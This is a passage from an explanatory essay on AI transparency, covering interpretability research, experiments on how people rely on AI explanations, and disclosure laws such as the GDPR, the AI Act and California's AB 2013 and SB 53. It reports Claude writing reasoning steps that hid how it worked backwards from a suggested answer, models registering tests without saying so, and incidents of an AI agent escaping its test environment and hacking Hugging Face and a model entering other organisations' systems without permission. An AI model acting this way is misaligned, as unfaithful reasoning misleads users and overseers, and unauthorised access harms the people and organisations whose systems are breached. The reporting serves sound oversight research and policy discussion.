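Lindsey and colleagues also examined Claude's internal computation in a version of the hint experiment. They asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round the result down, and added that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. The true value is about 0.755, which leads to 3. The diagram showed the suggested answer feeding into the 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. Someone who read only the written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation with a small error.

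The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A hospital could not expect such an explanation for every patient, and it would need a specialist to read the ones it got.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to make a model's internal activity easier to read by translating it into ordinary sentences. Their method starts with two copies of the model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second rebuilds the list from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference between the original and rebuilt lists, on the theory that a description good enough to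 rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them.

The descriptions contain real information, and they became more informative as training went on. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers used them to find cases in which the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test but its text did not mention this. They supported such findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. They also tested the descriptions on models deliberately trained to misbehave, so that the right diagnosis was known in advance. AI agents diagnosed these models better when they could read the descriptions.

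But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, and does not explicitly reward them for being faithful. A description could get the general subject right, which would be enough for a good reconstruction, and add a false detail without being penalized. As with a chain of thought, a reader could not be sure that the description was faithful.

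Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, which would have come closest to the explanations people ask AI systems for. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and it had become more urgent to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor models that write down less of their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

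Lindsey is more optimistic about turning internal activity into text. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. This is a sensible use of an imperfect tool, because a justified alarm can prompt an investigation even if the monitor misses other cases. However, an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her needs the explanation of her own case to be right.

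All of these methods also require access to a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of the tool for several popular open models, so outsiders can examine those models themselves. Customers who use Claude or GPT-6 receive only the text, so they depend on Anthropic or OpenAI to examine the activations and report the results.

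## Experiments and surveys on how people respond

Tests on models can show that an explanation is faithful, but not that a loan officer who reads it will make better decisions. She may ignore it, misread it, or assume the reasons are good just because the system gives some. Researchers study these reactions in experiments, mostly with members of the public paid to do tasks online.

### The standard experiment

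In a typical experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups. One group decides alone, another sees an AI system's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people are right, how often they follow wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject right advice (underreliance). They then usually use a questionnaire to measure how much people trusted the system.

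Suppose that loan officers judge 20 old applications, and the bank knows which of the loans were repaid. The AI's advice is right on 14 and wrong on 6. These invented results are for an average officer in each of three groups:

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation A | Advice with explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (14 cases) | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Follows wrong advice (6 cases) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
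| Agrees with the AI | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Decides correctly | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Each decision is a yes or a no, so an officer who rejects wrong advice is right. Explanation A raises officers' trust but not their accuracy, because it persuades them to follow the AI in two more cases where it is right and two more where it is wrong. Explanation B leaves their stated trust unchanged, but they now follow the AI when it is right and seldom when it is wrong. A company that measured only trust, or only agreement with the AI, would choose A.

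Accuracy can also be a misleading measure if the AI is much better than the people it advises. Suppose the AI were right on 18 of the 20 applications, and officers followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. Explanation A would then raise their accuracy from 71% to 80%, although they would be no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If the bank let the AI decide alone, accuracy would be 90%.

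### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a weakness in earlier experiments that seemed to show the benefits of explanations, which was that the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. Their own study, with 1,626 participants, used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so participants could not earn the bonus for exceeding 90% by copying it.

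People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they had an AI's advice and a score for its confidence. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations also brought no significant improvement over the confidence score on the other two tasks, book reviews and law questions. Across the tasks, explanations tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions, but not on the book reviews, where most people could see the AI's mistakes.

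Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. For the law questions, Bansal and colleagues adapted expert explanations from a preparation book and added an argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. Of the people who saw these explanations, 63% said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

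Interpretable models avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations, so one might expect them to do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, with 1,250 people, the model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions, except that the two models gave different prices for one unusual apartment.

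People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed it no more closely, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting its predicted price.

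In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model that added $350,000 for every bathroom badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see that weight stayed closer to the wrong price than those who couldn't. The team suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants also got a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. This short warning was more useful than seeing the model's workings, and it nearly eliminated the difference between participants who could see the formula and those who couldn't.

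These experiments count against the assumption that a user who can see a model's calculation will notice when it goes wrong. They do not refute the case for interpretable models in medicine, because their participants were laypeople pricing one apartment after another. The doctors who could flatten a misleading curve for asthma had expertise, and they had time to examine the model before anyone used it.

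Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' formula was accurate, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested the effect of a misleading explanation in *How do I fool you?*. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. They showed each of 41 law students either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, then asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

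| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, including race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

The last explanation omitted race and gender but gave the same prediction as the model for 98.2% of defendants in a test set, because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. The students looked for race and gender, as a good lawyer would, but didn't find them in the explanation. When six other students could question the model from different angles, for instance by asking how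 it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

### Explanations that people can check

People may follow wrong advice because checking it is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so few will read an explanation if that takes as long as doing the task. They tested this with 731 people in five studies, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time and explained its answer by drawing a line from the start to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

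In the first study, with 340 people, the line made no difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the line followed wrong advice less often than those who saw only the answer. Following a line to look for a broken wall is much quicker than solving a maze that size. Later studies supported the same account. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people relied less on wrong advice when a right answer paid more.

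The maze is an unusually favourable case, because the explanation completely proves the answer and any error in it is visible. A list of the facts that counted most against a loan applicant proves nothing about whether she will repay. Even if the loan officer checked the list against her file and found every fact correct, the prediction could still be wrong.

People do not always read the explanations an AI gives them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice, which most of them saw with an explanation. They spent less than five seconds on the second decision in 45% of cases. The researchers also showed some participants an explanation containing a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and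 87% missed it. The researchers concede that this was a poor test of effort, since the AI had just agreed with every one of those participants and they had little reason to read on. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's help, and people who took longer over the advice were no more accurate than those who glanced at it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

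Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the explanations made no significant difference. They said they had based their decision on the documents 68% of the time, more often than on anything else. This is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. The explanations may have replaced some checking, since 83% of the people without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants treated statistics in the text as a sign that a source was respectable.

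Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AI systems, and then decided again. In 1,440 such decisions, teams dropped wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. The study did not assign explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been more convincing in other ways. Features that did not indicate a right answer, such as quotations, also swayed the players, so an explanation can cite evidence and still mislead a reader who does not check it.

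Counterfactual explanations also helped people in one experiment when they gave ranges instead of single values. The usual kind gives a single value, such as the income of £45,000 that would have secured a loan. An interval-based one gives a range for each feature, which tells the reader more about how the model behaves. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds with feature-importance scores and with no explanation, in an experiment where 236 people estimated house prices. Only the people who saw intervals did significantly better than those who saw no explanation, and only they chose significantly more often to let the AI decide.

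But the advantage of intervals over the other explanations was not significant, so it is too early to call them the best kind. Intervals also did not make people better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house, which is a more direct test of whether they understood the AI. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so relying on it more was likely to help even if they could not tell its good estimates from its bad ones. When Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about a house, the effect on reliance disappeared.

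Few experiments involve professionals doing their own work. In one that did, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. The specialists worked without AI, with a black-box AI, or with a transparent version that also showed its confidence and the signals behind each mark. When they used the transparent version to review their finished work, their median performance was about 30% better than with the black box. The review took extra time, and most of them preferred to have the AI's help from the start. With only eight participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but using the AI for review makes sense because specialists who have already formed a view can compare it with the AI's reasons.

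### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects in standard deviations so that tasks scored differently could be compared. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

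Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, expertise in the task gives people the judgment that designers hoped explanations would provide.

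The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, all about generative AI and almost all newer than those in the first analysis. Again, people with AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. But this time the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

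This is the best evidence so far that explanations help, but it is weak evidence about transparency. It compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. They report the link for gains over people working alone, and an explanation can produce such gains just by persuading people to follow a system that is better than they are. An explanation from a language model may also teach the reader something about the task. A student can learn from reading why an answer is right even if the model reached the answer in a completely different way.

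*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), found only 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. It excluded studies that measured only agreement or accuracy. The 22 studies tested various ways to improve reliance, including explanations. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so professionals such as bank staff or doctors might respond differently.

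### Telling people about a system or its use

Researchers have tested how people respond when they learn how a system works in general, or only that someone used one. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied about a hundred students in an online course who graded one another's work. A program adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the program had calculated it, and some saw their classmates' individual grades as well.

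Students who got the grade they expected trusted the process equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the individual grades their classmates had given removed this benefit. The result shows that trust can fall as disclosure increases, and people often cite it as proof that too much transparency backfires. But the fall may have been reasonable, because a student who sees that her classmates disagreed widely about her work has learned something about how reliable her grade is.

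*The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Participants judged, for example, a professor who had used AI for grading or a company that had used it for an advertisement. They trusted those who disclosed the use less than those who said nothing, and softer wording, such as a note that a person had reviewed the work, did not prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the use.

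Disclosing the use of AI is therefore the better policy only for people who expect to be found out. This differs from the economic model in which people take silence as a bad sign, because participants who heard nothing about AI had no reason to think that information was missing. The professor who did not disclose using AI was no more trustworthy than the one who did. However, these experiments concern the use of AI, and customers who already know they are buying an AI system might react differently to a developer that publishes its test results.

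### What people say in surveys

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). To measure trust, they asked how willing people were to rely on what AI systems told them and to share information with those systems. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, though 66% used it regularly, and 70% thought it needed regulation. Respondents had more confidence in universities than in governments or commercial companies to develop and use AI in the public interest.

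In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell. In an earlier Pew survey of 5,410 adults, from August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Public opinion does not appear to have improved since, as AP-NORC headed its October 2026 poll "Most adults think AI is developing too fast".

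These answers show a wide demand for labels on AI-made content and little faith in the companies that would apply them. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of disclosure. Telling an interviewer that information is important takes no effort, and someone who wants a label on a picture may have no interest in a 200-page system card. Evidence of general unease about AI also doesn't show whether a particular disclosure would or should reduce that unease.

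### Where stated trust and behaviour part

In surveys, people say they want to know when AI was involved, but in experiments on disclosure they think less of anyone who tells them. Both findings can be true, since people want the information because it would change their judgement. A professor or a company therefore cannot assume that people will reward openness just because they ask for it. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of employees who used AI at work said they had hidden it or presented its output as their own.

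The same survey found that about two thirds of those employees had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. So distrusting AI in general does not make people careful in particular cases. Raees and Papangelis give two reasons why attitude and behaviour can differ. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without ever assessing its advice. Someone else may distrust a system but have to use it, like the loan officer whose employer makes her follow the score.

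Even within a single experiment, the relation between how much people say they trust a system and how often they follow it can be unclear. Warren and colleagues report that participants who expressed more trust in the fact-checking system followed its verdicts more often when all participants were counted together, but less often within each of the three groups. The groups had similar average trust and followed the system at similar rates, so these results can hardly both be right.

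Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by making them wait for it. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these interfaces reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by asking users which one they trusted would have rejected those versions.

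## Legal duties to disclose and explain, and their enforcement

Most people in the Melbourne and KPMG survey wanted AI regulated, and much existing regulation consists of duties to explain or disclose. A lender that refuses an applicant must tell her why, and she can usually enforce that duty herself. It is mostly up to regulators to enforce a developer's duties to publish documents or give them to officials and business customers. The people who might benefit from these duties, such as an author whose book is in the training data, may never have dealt with the company.

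### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give applicants reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state its main reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot report only that her score fell below the cut-off. They must also describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, which amounts to requiring a faithful explanation.

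This is still much less than a full explanation. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. A lender with a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or the average applicant. As in the SHAP example, the choice of comparison can change the main reason, so two banks with the same model could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

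In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. But Regulation B sets no test for post hoc explanations, so a bank could rely on a method such as LIME in good faith and send applicants wrong reasons for years. An applicant can sue for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but she would first need grounds to suspect that the bank's explanation was wrong.

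### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

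Credit agencies had a way around these rights, because they calculate scores but leave the lending to banks. When a lender refused someone credit, SCHUFA, the largest German agency, gave that person only a general account of its scoring. It kept the factors and weights secret and argued that the decision was the lender's. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank would have to explain a score it had not calculated. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the ruling did not settle how much information the agency must give.

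The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that implied her credit was very good.

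An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken Article 15. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. She sued again. The Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

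In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out giving her just a formula or a description of every step. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it lets the agency choose which of many possible changes to report. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that had led to her being refused the contract.

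The words "actually applied" rule out a merely plausible explanation. But CK could tell that something was wrong only because the agency's account contradicted the refusal. If the agency had blamed her debts when the real reason was her postcode, she would have had no such clue. The expert's list of other people's scores was meant to deal with this problem, but it would have exposed those people's data and perhaps the agency's methods.

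The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the applicant may see. It also found that an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. An applicant can therefore have warranted trust in an explanation she could not check herself, provided that the official who checked it was competent. The process is slow. More than five years passed between CK's first victory and the Court's ruling.

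The GDPR right also does not apply if a loan officer seriously considers each application and uses the score as one factor among several, because the decision is then not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers this case. A person whom a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

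She will probably have to wait for it, because the EU has postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those rules were due to apply (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, Euronews (2025) named loan assessment among the uses affected.

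### What the AI Act makes developers disclose

The same delay applies to Article 13, which requires the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the developer measured it, known circumstances that could make the system dangerous, and how people should oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance on particular groups and the data behind it. A bank that bought a credit model would get much of what it needs to judge the software company's tests, but the refused applicant would not, because the instructions go only to the bank.

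The rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are already in force. Under Article 53 a developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

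Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The transparency chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance from July 2025, provides a standard form for those two duties, with entries including the model's design, training process, data and energy use. Signatories agree to keep the form up to date and to consider publishing parts of it, but they are not obliged to publish any. Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*).

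The training summary is therefore the main document that the public gets. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said "This is how we can build trust in AI" when she presented the official template, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. The six-page template asks which public datasets the developer used, whether it licensed private ones, which websites supplied the most scraped text, whether it used customers' data or text from other models, and how it respected copyright and removed illegal content. Developers can give less detail about licensed data.

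Developers have had to publish summaries of their training data for new models since 2 August 2025, and have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older ones. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific advisers. A false summary could therefore go undetected for a long time.

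### Whether developers publish the summaries

The duty had no enforcer for its first year. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and the model card described the training data only very briefly. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled one.

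They scored these five documents on 242 criteria. They gave each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted the scores by importance, and averaged them into two marks, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people with rights to protect. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, got 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

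By August the researchers' group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 39 summaries. In December its website, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need one and had none. These are some of its grades:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
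| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The low grades mostly reflect missing detail. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticized most developers for disclosing that they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which of its many versions. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them, and some left out the names of their crawlers, which a website owner needs to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources that were then the subject of lawsuits, so an author who suspected that a developer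 had trained on a pirated copy of her book would have learned almost nothing from them.

These grades are judgements of quality, not findings that anyone broke the law. The researchers chose the weights themselves and marked developers down for leaving optional fields blank. In the first round, one researcher did the scoring and then checked it with another, which is a weaker test than two people scoring separately. Some of the 46 gaps may also be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it would not have to publish one for Sol if Sol were only a modest modification of Luna.

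A high grade does not prove that a disclosure is detailed or accurate. Bria, an image model that its developer says it trained only on licensed pictures, scored 95% for usefulness in the January audit, partly because the template asks so little about licensed data. The researchers could check whether the form was complete and clear, but they could not check whether it was true without access to the pictures. The small developers at the top of the table also have less to lose from disclosure. Several of them build open models as a matter of principle, while a company that faces copyright claims has good reason to be vague.

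The threat of fines seems to have had some effect. Six of the largest developers had no findable summaries in January, and all six had published some by December. New models and better searching account for part of the increase, but the duty had not changed, and the power to fine was new. The summaries were closer to the minimum that might avoid a fine than to what an author would need.

### The AI Office's first investigations

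The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, contrasts the requests with the cooperative approach of the year before. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the Office is also investigating whether developers have complied with the duty to publish summaries.

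*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received formal requests from the Office. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Office did not think they were enough. Regulators can therefore get information that the companies had not offered, although the public has not seen it. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Office may have the least power over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

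No fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models had been reported by early December 2026. The Office had held its powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence of compliance.

### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, whatever the size of the company, if the system dates from 2022 or later. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training data on its website, covering twelve topics, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts systems used only for security, operating aircraft, or national defence. It sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices.

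*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first training data summaries gave only broad descriptions. The statute requires little more. An illustrator who wonders whether xAI's chatbot Grok was trained on her drawings might learn a dataset's name and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

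Even so, xAI sued to stop the law in December 2025. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed that the state was violating the constitution by taking its property without payment, forcing it to speak, and applying a law too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional.

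California replied on appeal that the law regulates commercial speech, which American courts let governments control more tightly than political speech. The attorney general said the disclosed facts "will help consumers decide" which model to use, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, sided with the state, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that disclosure laws can break the companies' monopoly on information about their own systems. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

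A summary as general as the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly destroy a trade secret, and xAI has published summaries of its training data under the European rules. This is a difficulty for xAI, but California has one too, because summaries that general may not help a customer choose. The court can decide whether California may require the summaries without deciding whether anybody reads them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such policies often miss their aims because their designers take too little account of research on what makes disclosure effective.

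### State laws on frontier models

Three states have passed laws about the most powerful models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new model; report serious incidents to the state | $1 million per violation |
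| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The report for each new model must summarise those assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. A smaller frontier developer has to provide only a basic report on the model's uses and restrictions. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

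Several companies already had voluntary frameworks of this kind. SB 53 makes them enforceable by allowing penalties for large developers that break their own frameworks or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives outsiders a new but modest reason to believe the documents. A million-dollar penalty is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that the full duties cover. The law also sets no minimum standard of safety, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less or using vaguer words. A dangerous model trained with less computation may also fall outside the law.

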